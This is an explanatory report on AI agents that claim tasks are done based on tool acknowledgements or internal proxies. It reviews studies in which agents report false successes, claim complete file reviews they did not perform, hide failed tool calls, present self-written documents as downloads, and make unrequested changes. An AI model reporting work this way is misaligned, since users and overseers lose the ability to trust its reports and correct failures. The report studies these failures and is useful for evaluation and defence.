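# When AI agents report success from internal proxies instead of real-world outcomes

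## What has to happen before a task is really done?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it stops. It usually ends by reporting what it did, and the person or program that set the task relies on that report. Sometimes the agent reports that it has issued a refund or changed a booking when no refund exists and the booking is unchanged. Often it has treated an intermediate event as proof of the result, such as a server accepting a request, a program writing a line to a log, or the model ticking an item off its own list. Clinical trials have long made a similar substitution, often measuring a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, in place of the strokes that patients want to avoid.

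### The agent loop

The language model inside an agent only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, does everything else. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, the developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and the arguments it takes. To use one, the model writes a structured request, for instance to create a refund for a given order and amount. Code outside the model carries out the request and adds the output to the conversation as a tool result. The model then either calls another tool or writes a message to the user.

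The model never sees the code behind a tool. As Anthropic notes, it gets only the developer's description and the returned result. If a refund tool returns "success" without contacting the payment company, the model receives the same input as it would after a real refund. It can look for further evidence only by calling another tool, if the developer has supplied one. In long runs, the model may also write its last message from a condensed account of its first steps. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the harness of OpenAI's coding agent replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length.

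The harness keeps running as long as the model makes tool calls. When the model produces an ordinary message instead, the turn ends and control returns to the user. Bolin gives the example of a message announcing that the agent has added a file the user asked for. That message ends the turn whether or not the file exists. Developers can add a check at this point, but the basic loop has none.

### From request to result

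Suppose a customer returns a lamp and asks a shop's AI support agent for the $80 back. The agent has one tool that requests a refund from a payment company and another that sends a confirmation email. There are six steps between the first tool call and a satisfied customer, and each proves less than it might seem to at first glance.

| Step | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent issues the call | The model asked for a refund with certain arguments | Whether the request arrived; whether the order and amount are right |
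| 2. The payment company accepts the request | The request arrived in a valid form | Whether the company will carry it out |
| 3. A program queues or logs the job | A record of the intention exists | Whether the job runs, and runs only once |
| 4. The payment company executes the payment | The money has left the shop's balance | Whether the customer's bank takes it |
| 5. The money reaches the account | The customer has that sum | Whether it was the right sum, and what the customer wanted |
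| 6. The customer's problem is gone | The task has served its purpose | Little, but no tool reports this step |

Payment systems tend to use status names that suggest more progress than has been made. Stripe, which processes payments for merchants, shows a refund as "Refunded" once it has initiated the refund. Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses* warns that this doesn't guarantee the money has arrived, and gives a processing time of five to ten business days. For refunds by bank transfer, the status `succeeded` means that Stripe expects the money to arrive. According to Stripe's *Refund bank transfer payments*, the status goes back to `requires_action` if the customer's bank returns the funds, so a program that stopped checking after `succeeded` would then have a wrong record.

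A refund can fail for ordinary reasons even after the payment company accepts a valid request. If the customer has closed the account, the money goes back to the shop's balance, which can take up to 30 days according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. A refund can also stay pending because the shop's balance is too low to cover it, according to Stripe's *Fix your pending refund*, and Stripe automatically fails such a refund after 45 days.

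The confirmation email also goes through several steps. In Amazon's cloud email service, SES, a "Send" event means that the service has accepted the message and will try to deliver it. AWS's *Monitoring your Amazon SES sending activity* explains that the service counts a send even when the address is on a suppression list and the message is not delivered. A "Delivery" event means that the message reached the recipient's mail server, but the customer may still never see it. The email also adds no evidence about the refund. If the agent sends it as soon as the payment company accepts the request, the shop's log shows two successes, but the second depends entirely on the first.

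An agent may finish its run within minutes, but the refund takes days. Even if everything works, step 5 hasn't happened yet when the agent writes its final report, so no check at that point could confirm it. The agent can truthfully report that it requested $80 and that the payment company accepted the request, and it can pass on the expected date. Somebody has to decide beforehand which step a task must reach before it counts as done, and who will check again later.

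### What the agent is told and what changed

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes a tool call's effect channel, through which the action changes the world, from its response channel, through which the agent gets a report of the result. The paper writes a tool call as (a, r, S, S′), where a is the action, r is the response, and S and S′ are the true states of the world before and after the action. For the refund, a is the request, r is the payment company's reply, and S and S′ are the company's records before and after.

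A tool is faithful if its reply always matches the change of state, which they write as

r ≡ (S → S′).

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues call a tool "atomic" if its reply accurately reports what happened. In databases, where the term comes from, it means that a transaction goes through completely or not at all. A payment can go through completely while the reply gets lost on the network, so "faithful" is a safer name for such a tool. The researchers argue that earlier work on teaching models to use tools assumed the replies were faithful.

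With real tools, what the agent sees can differ from what happened in two ways. In the first, a payment succeeds but the reply never arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. If it treats the timeout as a failure and tries again, it pays the customer twice, for a total of $160. In the second, the reply reports success although the state has changed only in part or not at all. For example, a web service can return code 200, the standard code for a successful request, after applying only some of the intended changes. False reports of completion come from this second kind of mismatch, but fixing one kind can make the other worse, because an agent that has learned to distrust every reply and repeat its calls will pay some customers twice.

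What the agent needs is a statement about S′ itself. A postcondition is a checkable statement about the target system that is true only if the action took full effect. For the lamp it might read:

C(S′) = [a refund exists for this order] ∧ [its amount is $80] ∧ [its status is `succeeded`]

All three parts have to hold. Checking only the first would pass a refund of $8. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues similarly note that an invoice's row can exist in the table with the wrong contents. They also concede that software cannot infer a postcondition from the tool call, so somebody who knows the task has to write it and choose which state S′ describes. The statement above describes the payment company's records, and it can be true while the customer's bank account is still $80 short.

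### False success, honest failure and overclaim

An acknowledgement is a tool's reply that it received, accepted or finished a request without an error. An internal proxy is a state inside the agent's process, such as "queued", "logged" or "marked done", that someone takes as evidence of an effect outside it. For example, OpenAI's coding agent has a tool for updating its task plan. If a model used it to mark "issue refund" as complete, that would update the plan but wouldn't change anything at the payment company. A completion signal is any message or status that someone relies on to conclude that a task is done, so an acknowledgement, a ticked item and a final report can all be completion signals.

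A false success occurs when an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the target system contradicts the claim. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's agent that tells a customer it has refunded $686 to a card when the database has no record of the refund. False successes made up 3% to 48% of failed runs in the customer-service tests that Advani analysed, depending on the type of service. In an honest failure, the agent says it did not complete the task, perhaps because it could not override a rule. The customer gets no refund in either case, but after an honest failure they know to ask someone else.

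An overclaim is a final report of work that the agent's own record of tool calls shows it did not do, regardless of the state of the target system. Often a report is both an overclaim and a false success. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, which describes software for testing agents, opens with a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request. The reply is an overclaim because the agent never made the change, and a false success because the field for special requests is still empty.

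An agent can report a false success without overstating what it did. Suppose the support agent calls the refund tool with the right order and amount, gets the reply "refund complete", and repeats this to the customer. A fault at the payment company then stops the refund from being processed. The customer never receives the money, even though the agent did everything it reported doing and its record supports its report.

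An agent can also complete a task but misreport how it did so. It might refund $80 without contacting the warehouse, then report that it had confirmed the return there first. The refund went through, but part of the report is invented. Advani points to work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas on "corrupt success", in which an agent reaches the right end state by improper means. They found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that a benchmark had scored as successes. The figures don't measure overclaims alone, because the violations include skipped policy checks as well as invented communications. The figures do show that a correct end state is weak evidence that the agent followed the required steps.

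An investigator can find an overclaim by reading the agent's record carefully. To find a false success without an overclaim, the investigator has to check the target system, because the record contains the same misleading tool reply that the agent relied on. Microsoft built its test software to allow this check by giving the evaluator a view of the underlying data, separate from the tool replies that the agent sees.

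### The valve at Three Mile Island

Confusion between a command and its effect contributed to the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. On March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam and water. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), a light on the control panel indicated that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. The light showed only that the signal to close had been sent, so they were treating the equivalent of step 1 in the refund example as evidence of step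 5.

The control room got the light after the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, according to the President's Commission. Whoever chose the design wanted to catch that failure, but wired the light to the command sent to the valve, so it didn't show whether the valve had actually closed.

The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute, but the operators cut the flow to less than 100. The water level was rising in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure, and they feared overfilling the system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains why they trusted that level. The vessel around the reactor core had no water gauge because it was always full in normal operation, and the staff took a high level in the pressurizer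 to mean that water covered the core. That was normally correct, but during the accident, steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the reading rose while the core was losing its coolant.

Unlike an agent with a single tool reply, the operators had other evidence. Under one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the valve was a sign that the valve was open, and the pipe reached 285°F. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, knew that a slight leak had kept the pipe near 200°F for some time, and expected the pipe to stay hot for a while after the valve had opened and closed. An alarm for water in the basement of the reactor building went off at 4:11. Someone who already believed that the valve was shut could find an innocent explanation for each reading. Besides the light, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island blamed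 poor training, confusing procedures and a control room in which more than 100 alarms sounded in the early stages.

At 6:22 the operators closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. It is uncertain who thought of it. A representative of the reactor's manufacturer had asked about that valve on a conference call shortly after six, while one operator testified that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to try. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core was above the water. The commission concluded that if the operators had realised the relief valve was open and closed the backup valve early on, the accident would have been little more than a minor inconvenience to the company that ran the plant.

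## How often do agents report success when the record shows otherwise?

Researchers can have an AI agent repeat a task thousands of times in a simulated system and count how often its report differs from the true state. The published rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the task and the denominator. Dividing false reports by failed runs gives the chance that an agent claims success after it has failed, while dividing by all runs gives the share of users it misleads. Someone who has just received a success report would rather know what share of success reports are false, but few studies state this directly.

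### Customer service

Advani analyzed 9,876 runs by eight models from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service in which a second language model plays the customer. A program checks each run by comparing the final database with the correct one. The agents, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed 1,730 times. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message and found 616 false successes and 753 honest failures. The other 361 messages contained both kinds of wording or neither.

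The 616 false successes make up 36% of failures but only 6% of all runs, because the agents completed 82% of the tasks. If they also reported success in every run that worked, about 7% of their success reports were false. The first two percentages can differ much more. An agent that fails once in a hundred runs and reports success every time would have a false-success rate of 100% among failures and 1% among all runs.

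| Service | Runs | Failures | False successes among failures | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

In the airline and retail tests, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer can also check and change the system's state, which might explain why false successes are so rare there. But this is a correlation from one domain with 15 false successes, and telecom differs in other ways, since its tasks involve troubleshooting devices rather than changing orders and bookings. Advani treats the link as a hypothesis to test on more services of the same kind. Excluding telecom raises the overall rate of false successes to about 10% of runs.

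The share of failures that were false successes varied as widely between models as between services. It was 13% for GPT-5.2, 30% to 35% for the two Anthropic models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which reasons at length before it answers.

Labels based on wording can overcount or undercount false successes. Advani used lists of phrases, so "successfully" pointed to a false success and "unable" to an honest failure. A person who read 200 of the labelled messages agreed with 91.5% of the labels, but that sample left out the 361 unclear messages. If all of those were false successes, the share among failures would be 56% instead of 36%. The phrase lists also cover only the last message, which could cause an overcount. If an agent makes a refund and truthfully says so, but forgets to change the customer's address as well, the run fails, and the true sentence about the refund could get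 it labelled a false success.

In AppWorld, a test built on simulated personal apps, agents write "success" or "fail" into a database field when they finish, so their claims can be counted without interpreting their wording. In an older set of AppWorld runs, Advani found 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, and the agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them (76%). The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, so the rate reflects 2024 agents and is weak evidence about current ones. It also covers only two of the four agent designs in the data, because the other two wrote "success" every time they finished, and it excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing anything. Still, the result shows that Advani's phrase lists alone don't explain the mismatch between claims and outcomes.

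### Runs that look finished

A company that monitors its agents can often see only the transcript. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured how many failures such a monitor would miss. They analysed 121,680 runs on ThinkingBox-Bench, Microsoft's set of 507 simulated business tasks, with 12 models attempting each task 20 times. Of these runs, 79,853 failed, meaning that the final records didn't match the correct ones.

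In 85% of the failed runs, the agent ended the conversation normally, with a final message that asked no question. In 81%, it had also made at least one tool call that changes records. In 67%, the last tool reply also contained no explicit error, so a monitor that looked for all three signs would have accepted these runs.

Not all of these runs are false successes. An agent that explains why it cannot help also ends the conversation normally, and it may have changed a record first, for example by passing the support ticket to a colleague. For 477 of the 507 tasks, the test ignores what the final message says. The 67% therefore measures how unreliable the outward signs of completion are, and the share of agents that claimed success is unknown. On those tasks, a run can also pass if the agent makes the right change but describes it wrongly.

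In the final records, a field held the wrong value in 78% of the failures, there was a change nobody had asked for in 43%, and an expected record or change was missing in 25%. These categories overlap, but the agent evidently changed something incorrectly more often than it left out an expected change. A postcondition therefore has to rule out unwanted changes as well as confirm the intended one.

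Microsoft's figure for correct-looking calls that leave the wrong result looks much lower. In its first release of the benchmark, which also covered 12 models, an average of 12.1% of failures fell under "wrong state change", where a call went through but altered the wrong thing. Another 77.5% fell under "tool usage", which covers errors and unsuccessful lookups from which the agent did not recover. The two sets of figures are compatible because each failed run gets only one category and, as Li and colleagues explain, tool errors take precedence. A run with an early error and a later call that changed the wrong booking counts under tool usage, so at least 12.1% of failures included a wrong state change.

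Some failures may also come from faults in the benchmark rather than from the agent. The customer in these tests is another language model, and it sometimes invents details. Li and colleagues had two models check 19,390 of its replies. The models flagged 6.3% as unsupported or contradictory, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they sampled. The flagged replies occurred in 895 conversations. Even if all of those conversations had failed because of an invented detail, they would account for about 15% of the sample's 5,835 ordinary failures. Each task also has a single correct end state. The designers tried to exclude tasks with several defensible outcomes, but if any slipped through, an agent could be marked wrong for a reasonable choice.

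Repeating each task 20 times also showed that one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. GPT-5.4, the best model in Microsoft's first release, completed 462 of the 507 tasks at least once but only 128 in all 20 attempts.

### Claims of a complete review

In some tasks the agent changes nothing outside its own report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files, then checked whether the agents had opened the files. Their test, OverclaimBench, measures the work agents did, not its external effects, so its results concern overclaims rather than false successes as defined above.

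The test has five tasks: planning a software team's work from its backlog, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. The files always fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews, so an agent could have met the request by honestly describing a partial review.

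Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if a single line unique to it appeared in any tool result. Even by this lenient standard, agents touched every file in only 32% of runs. A language model then compared each final report with the list of untouched files. In 53% of the 774 incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. It didn't mention the gap in 28% and admitted it in 20%. Smyth and colleagues classify both the explicit claims and the omissions as "misleading". Together, these make up 80% of incomplete reviews and 55% of all runs.

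How the models compare depends on whether leaving out the gap counts as misleading. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but it didn't mention the gap in another 66%. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed to have read everything in 59% of its incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the rest. Grok-4.6 therefore looks far more honest than Opus 5 when only explicit claims count. When omissions count too, Opus 5 has the lowest misleading rate of the twelve models, and GPT-5.6-luna has the highest, at 96%.

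The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each collection to see whether the gaps mattered. Agents that touched every file missed 32% of the defects, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 77%, so overclaiming doesn't explain the missed defects. Agents miss defects because they don't read the relevant lines. They reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had read and 2% of the others. A false claim, however, gives the user no reason to look again.

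Agents can also hand parts of a job to subagents, which are further copies of a model that do their part and report back. In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents for six Claude and GPT models. In both model families, requiring subagents increased the share of runs that touched every file, though not clearly for GPT-5.6-terra. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share of misleading reports rose for the Claude models and stayed near 100% for the GPT models.

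The rise for the Claude models doesn't prove that delegation made them less honest. Delegation turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones, so the incomplete runs with delegation aren't directly comparable to those without it, and the remaining gaps may have been harder for the main agent to notice. Fewer reviews had gaps with delegation, but the reports on those that did failed to disclose them in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

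### Tasks that nobody could complete

An experimenter can guarantee failure by making the task impossible. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 200 such tasks to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They use the term "upward deception" for a report that shows more success than the run itself, and write it as

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g),

where g is the user's goal, R is the final report, τ is the full record of the run, and Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The condition holds when the report indicates success and the record shows failure. Despite the word "deception", it requires no intent to deceive.

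In one set of 40 tasks, Guo and colleagues disabled the agents' file-reading tools and asked questions about a file. The tools returned error messages, but the agents still answered without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. In another set, the user asked for a document that did not exist online. The agents failed to report this in 61% of cases, and in 45% they wrote a document themselves and presented it as the download.

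An agent that disclosed one kind of failure did not necessarily disclose a similar one. GPT-5 always disclosed the problem when the document did not exist, but it did not report the failed download in 72.5% of cases when the document was real and the agent had no tool to download it.

Some failures went unreported because many tasks required a fixed answer format, such as one choice from a list, which left little room to say that the file would not open. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. In a separate test with the same models, they added instructions not to guess and to report any problem, and the rate fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. Developers can therefore prevent many unreported failures with better instructions, but a large share remains.

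Newer models show similar results on web tasks with altered conditions. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports that four of six text-based agents declared the task finished in at least 99% of the altered runs, and that between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared the task finished in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those runs, respectively, had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return an item to a shop, received a forged success reply and stopped without checking the order, which was the only way to discover the failure. Unlike the agents with broken file tools, it had no error message to report.

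### Robots and the effect of test conditions

Agents that control robots can check the result of their work through a camera, but they often don't. *RUIBench* (2026) tested two coding agents on 30 robot tasks. Claude Code claimed completion in 82% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 71%. They made most of these claims without taking another look. A separate model that saw only the last images the agents had received recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's, so the evidence of failure was usually visible.

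*CodeActionBench* (2026), another robotics test, found much lower rates. The agent ends each attempt by calling a tool with a field for stating whether it succeeded. An agent built on OpenAI's Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts, and two built on Anthropic's Opus models did so in 13 of 38 and 11 of 41. It is unclear why the rates were lower. The field may have helped, although the AppWorld agents had one too and wrote "success" in three quarters of their failures. The tests also differ in their models, tasks and instructions.

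These robot agents made 75 attempts each, so we can calculate all three rates and compare them with the results from the other tests.

| Test | Share of failed runs | Share of all runs | Share of success reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (Advani) | 36% | 6% | about 7% |
| Robot tasks (*CodeActionBench*) | 15–34% | 4–17% | 5–27% |
| File reviews, explicit claims only (Smyth and colleagues) | 53% | 36% | at least 53% |
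| Business tasks, runs that look finished (Li and colleagues) | 67% | 44% | at least 56% |
| Impossible tasks, average by type (Guo and colleagues) | 54–76% | 54–76% | 100% by design |

The figures marked "at least" assume that every successful run also claimed success or looked finished. If some did not, the false share would be higher. For the business tasks, the last column refers to runs that look finished, not to explicit reports of success. The pool also includes weak models that a company would be unlikely to deploy. In Microsoft's first release, pass rates ranged from 65% for GPT-5.4 to under 5% for Mistral-Large-3.

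Several of these tests are deliberately hard. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with evidence scattered across many files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaims. They developed the tasks mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models, and they warn against applying the rates to agent tasks in general. Guo and colleagues used tasks that could not be completed honestly. A company whose agents handle routine requests should expect a much lower rate of false reports than either study found.

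The share of false claims among failed runs is less obviously inflated, because difficult tasks produce more failures but don't necessarily make an agent more likely to misreport each one. In Advani's AppWorld data, that share fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest. Nobody designed the tau2-bench tasks to provoke false reports, yet agents still claimed success in more than a third of their failures there. A company can therefore reduce the number of false reports by giving agents tasks they usually complete, but it shouldn't count on them to report the failures that remain.

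### What users notice

Agents also make false reports in ordinary use, but the evidence doesn't give a rate per task. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang et al., 2026) studied 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. According to Smyth and colleagues, inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found. That is a share of episodes in which something had already gone wrong, not of all sessions.

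Chat logs are also an incomplete record of what an agent did. Tang and colleagues describe cases where an agent was labeled as skipping a task, but its tool calls and edits may be missing from the log. They also count a label as doubtful when the log shows no objection from the developer. That guards against false accusations, but a developer who believed a false report wouldn't object to it either.

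Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for complaints in 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. A language model identified 4,367 posts that described an agent mishandling a task, covering 6,623 separate failures. In 679 of these failures (10.3%), the agent had misreported its own actions, making this the fourth most common of 23 kinds of failure. One user found that an agent had reported working updates to all 15 files when one file had none.

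Mittal and colleagues warn that such counts don't show how common a failure is. To test this, they surveyed 73 experienced users, who read descriptions of failures and said which they had experienced. The ranking of failures by how commonly participants had experienced them had almost no correlation with the ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement). People post about what they notice and find worth reporting, and the participants expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. They placed misreported actions among the failures that are both serious and hard to catch. After an agent made changes beyond its task, one participant began reviewing every code change before accepting it instead of trusting the agent's summary.

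## How can a tool report success when nothing happened?

Researchers forged the success reply that misled Gemini 3.1 Pro when it tried to return an item to a shop, but ordinary tools can also mislead an agent without tampering. Most acknowledgements confirm only an early step, such as the arrival of a request, and the requested action can still fail afterwards. The harness can also change what a program does by running it in a way its developers didn't expect. In both cases, the evidence is already misleading when the model receives it.

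### What common acknowledgements mean

Many tools send requests to web services over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use, and receive a three-digit status code in reply. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard, defines codes that begin with 2 to mean that the server received, understood and accepted the request. Code 200 ("OK") means that the request succeeded. When the request is a POST, the type commonly used to start an action such as a refund, the body of a 200 reply gives the action's status or results. A server can therefore return 200 with a body that describes the refund as pending. If the tool passes only the code to the model, it omits the refund's status.

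HTTP status code 202 ("Accepted") means that the server has accepted the request but has not finished processing it. The server may still refuse the request when it processes it. The HTTP standard, as quoted on the reference page *2××*, calls this reply "intentionally noncommittal". HTTP has no way to send a second status code later, so the server should tell the client where to check on progress. If the tool never checks, the agent doesn't learn the outcome.

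A 202 reply may mean only that the server has checked the request's format and put the request in an internal queue, according to http.dev's *202 Accepted*. A queue is a stored list of jobs for another program, often called a worker, to carry out. The server sends the reply before the worker starts, so the reply can't show whether the worker is switched off, rejects the job or crashes halfway through.

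Email depends on queues too. Mail servers pass messages to each other using a protocol called SMTP, and a server that accepts a message replies "250 OK". *RFC 5321 SMTP* (Klensin, 2008) explains that this reply means the server has accepted responsibility for delivering the message, but it may not have delivered it yet. If the next server is unreachable, the sending server keeps the message in a queue and tries again, usually at intervals of at least 30 minutes, and it should generally keep trying for at least four to five days. Notices of non-delivery go to the message's return address. If an agent sends an email on Monday, the notice could arrive on Friday in a mailbox that the agent never reads.

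Wu's *Why Our AI Agent Kept Lying to Us* describes a similar problem at a company that builds AI agents. The company's agent sent marketing emails through an online service and logged each one as "sent" when it received code 200. That code confirmed only that the service had accepted the email from the agent's tool. The sender's address was misconfigured in a way the service didn't detect, and a mail server later rejected the messages. The logs looked good for four days, but nobody replied.

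A command-line program returns a number called its exit status when it ends, and by convention 0 means no error. The program's developer decides what counts as an error. For example, if a program asks whether to delete some files and the user answers "no", it can return 0 because deleting nothing was the correct behavior. Agents also often join commands with a pipe, which feeds the output of one into the next. By default, the shell returns only the last command's status, which can hide an earlier failure.

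| Acknowledgement | What it confirms | How the effect can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP 200 | The server handled the request successfully | The action is still pending, or another service rejects it later |
| HTTP 202 | The server accepted the request for processing | The server refuses the request when it starts processing |
| Job queued | The job is on a list | No worker runs the job, or the worker crashes partway |
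| SMTP "250 OK" | A mail server took responsibility for the message | A later server rejects the message, or the retries run out |
| Exit status 0 | The program ended without what it treats as an error | The program skipped the action, or an earlier command in a pipe failed |

A tool's developer can also add a misleading message. In *The model will tell you it worked when it didn't* (2026), Leth, a developer who uses Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes a website feature that notifies search engines when a page changes. The feature reported the number of pages it had tried to submit as the number submitted, even though the search service was rejecting all of them. A control for clearing stored copies of pages also reported success for page names that didn't exist. Leth noticed the pattern only when rereading that quarter's notes, which showed three features with the same defect.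 An agent that called such a tool would have unknowingly passed on the wrong number.

### Four failure modes

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues list four ways in which a tool's reply can come apart from its effect. All four could happen to the $80 refund for the lamp:

- Timeout after dispatch: the payment company issues the refund, but the reply doesn't reach the agent in time.
- Delayed visibility: the refund exists, but the agent looks for it in a copy of the database that hasn't received the update yet.
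- Partial success: the company applies only some of the intended changes, for example recording the refund without its amount, and may still return code 200.
- Stale conflict: a colleague has changed the order since the agent last read it, so the agent's request no longer fits and fails.

Only partial success leads directly to a false success. After a timeout or a delayed update, the agent sees a failure where there was none. A stale conflict is fairly harmless if the system rejects the request with an error. If the system doesn't check whether the record has changed, it may accept the agent's request, erase the colleague's change and report success. Delayed updates also make it harder to verify the result in the target system, because a check made too early can miss a refund that exists.

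### Lost replies and repeated actions

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues measured how often retries repeat an action that has already worked, using a simulated service that produced all four kinds of fault at set rates. They told an agent running on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite to repeat failed calls without first checking whether they had taken effect. The agent had to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message in one task, and record an invoice in the other. It did each task 25 times at each of three fault levels. It repeated a completed action in 20% of runs on the customer task at the lowest fault level, and in 76% of runs on the invoice task at the highest, where 35% of calls could time out after taking effect.

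These rates depend on the faults and on the instruction not to check, so they don't measure how often agents repeat actions in ordinary use. But a test of the final state can miss repeated actions. At the highest fault level, 96% of the invoice runs ended with correct records, although the agent had repeated a write in 76% of them. Writing the same invoice details twice may do no harm, but a customer will notice a second welcome message.

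The email standard includes a precaution against this error. After sending a message, a program should wait at least ten minutes for the "250 OK". Klensin warns that if the program gives up too early and resends, the recipient will typically get several copies, because the receiving server has already accepted the first one.

A retry can also lead to a wrong result when the original request was only slow. Suppose an agent sets a stock count to 10, gets no reply, and tries again successfully. It then sets the count to 20 and gets a confirmation. If the first request now reaches the server, the count goes back to 10. Each reply was correct when the agent received it, but the final count is wrong.

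*Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (Li, 2026) produced this kind of failure with real tools by delaying the first call. The tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software, which lets developers mark a tool as safe to repeat. In tests of a file-writing tool with this label, six of nine runs without extra protection left the file with the wrong contents, including three that left a mixture of old and new text. In another test, the file was briefly empty after the retry had already reported success. Repeating a write is harmless if nothing else is happening, but the label doesn't cover an earlier write that is still in progress.

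Waiting for the first reply avoids the problem only if the reply arrives. In a test where it never did, a rule that always waited completed none of nine tasks. A rule that retried immediately completed all nine, but three ended in the wrong state. Li chose delays that would expose the problem, so these results show that it can happen but not how often.

### Commands that ask a question

Many command-line programs ask for a confirmation, a password or a menu choice before they act. A person would type an answer, but when an agent runs the program, the harness determines what the program receives. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when nobody answers. The study collected 158 commands from 77 programs and ran each one three times under up to three conditions. With closed input, the program immediately reaches the end of its input. With an open pipe, it waits on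 a channel that nobody writes to. With a terminal, it waits at a simulated screen and keyboard where nobody types. After each run, a separate check tested whether the requested action had happened.

| Outcome | Closed input (156 commands) | Open pipe (157) | Terminal (125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited until stopped | 14 | 101 | 123 |
| Ended with an error status | 81 | 35 | 0 |
| Returned 0 without doing the action | 18 | 1 | 0 |
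| Acted without the confirmation | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Completed normally | 31 | 13 | 2 |

The totals differ mainly because the 33 Windows commands were not run in the terminal condition. With closed input, about half of the commands ended with an error, which an agent can see. But 18 of the 156 (11.5%) returned status 0 without doing what was asked. For example, `rm -i`, which asks before deleting each file, left the files in place, and `docker system prune`, which clears unused data, removed nothing. These 18 make up 30% of the 61 commands that neither waited nor ended with an error.

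With closed input, 10 of the 47 commands that asked for a confirmation skipped the action and returned 0, as did 5 of the 13 that showed a menu. None of the 32 commands that asked for a password or other credential did so, and most ended with an error. Programs seem more likely to treat a missing confirmation as a "no" than a missing credential, which is a sensible default if a person is there to notice.

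Some programs treat a missing answer as a "yes". When their input was closed, so they couldn't receive an answer, 12 commands went ahead without the confirmation they normally request. `ssh-keygen`, which creates keys for logging in to other computers, made a key with an empty passphrase. Yang and colleagues also describe a migration script, which changes a database's structure. When its question went unanswered, the script deleted the database and returned 0, the code for success, and the agent reported that the rows were still there.

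Yang and colleagues chose these commands because they prompt for input, so the 11.5% doesn't apply to commands in general. But a developer can't easily avoid the problem with a list of risky commands. The researchers assembled 4,855 commands and trained programs to predict which ones would wait for input. The best program reached an average precision of only 0.48 for pipes and 0.40 for terminals on unfamiliar software, where 1 is perfect.

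### How harnesses run commands

The same command can end differently in two harnesses because they connect its input differently. Yang and colleagues examined eight harnesses on Linux. All except Terminus 2 closed the input when the harness itself ran without a terminal, as in an automated job, but their handling of input varied much more when a terminal was available.

| Harness | Input when a terminal is available | Time limit for a command |
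|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Closed | Moves to the background after 120 s |
| Codex CLI | Closed | Tool returns after 10 s |
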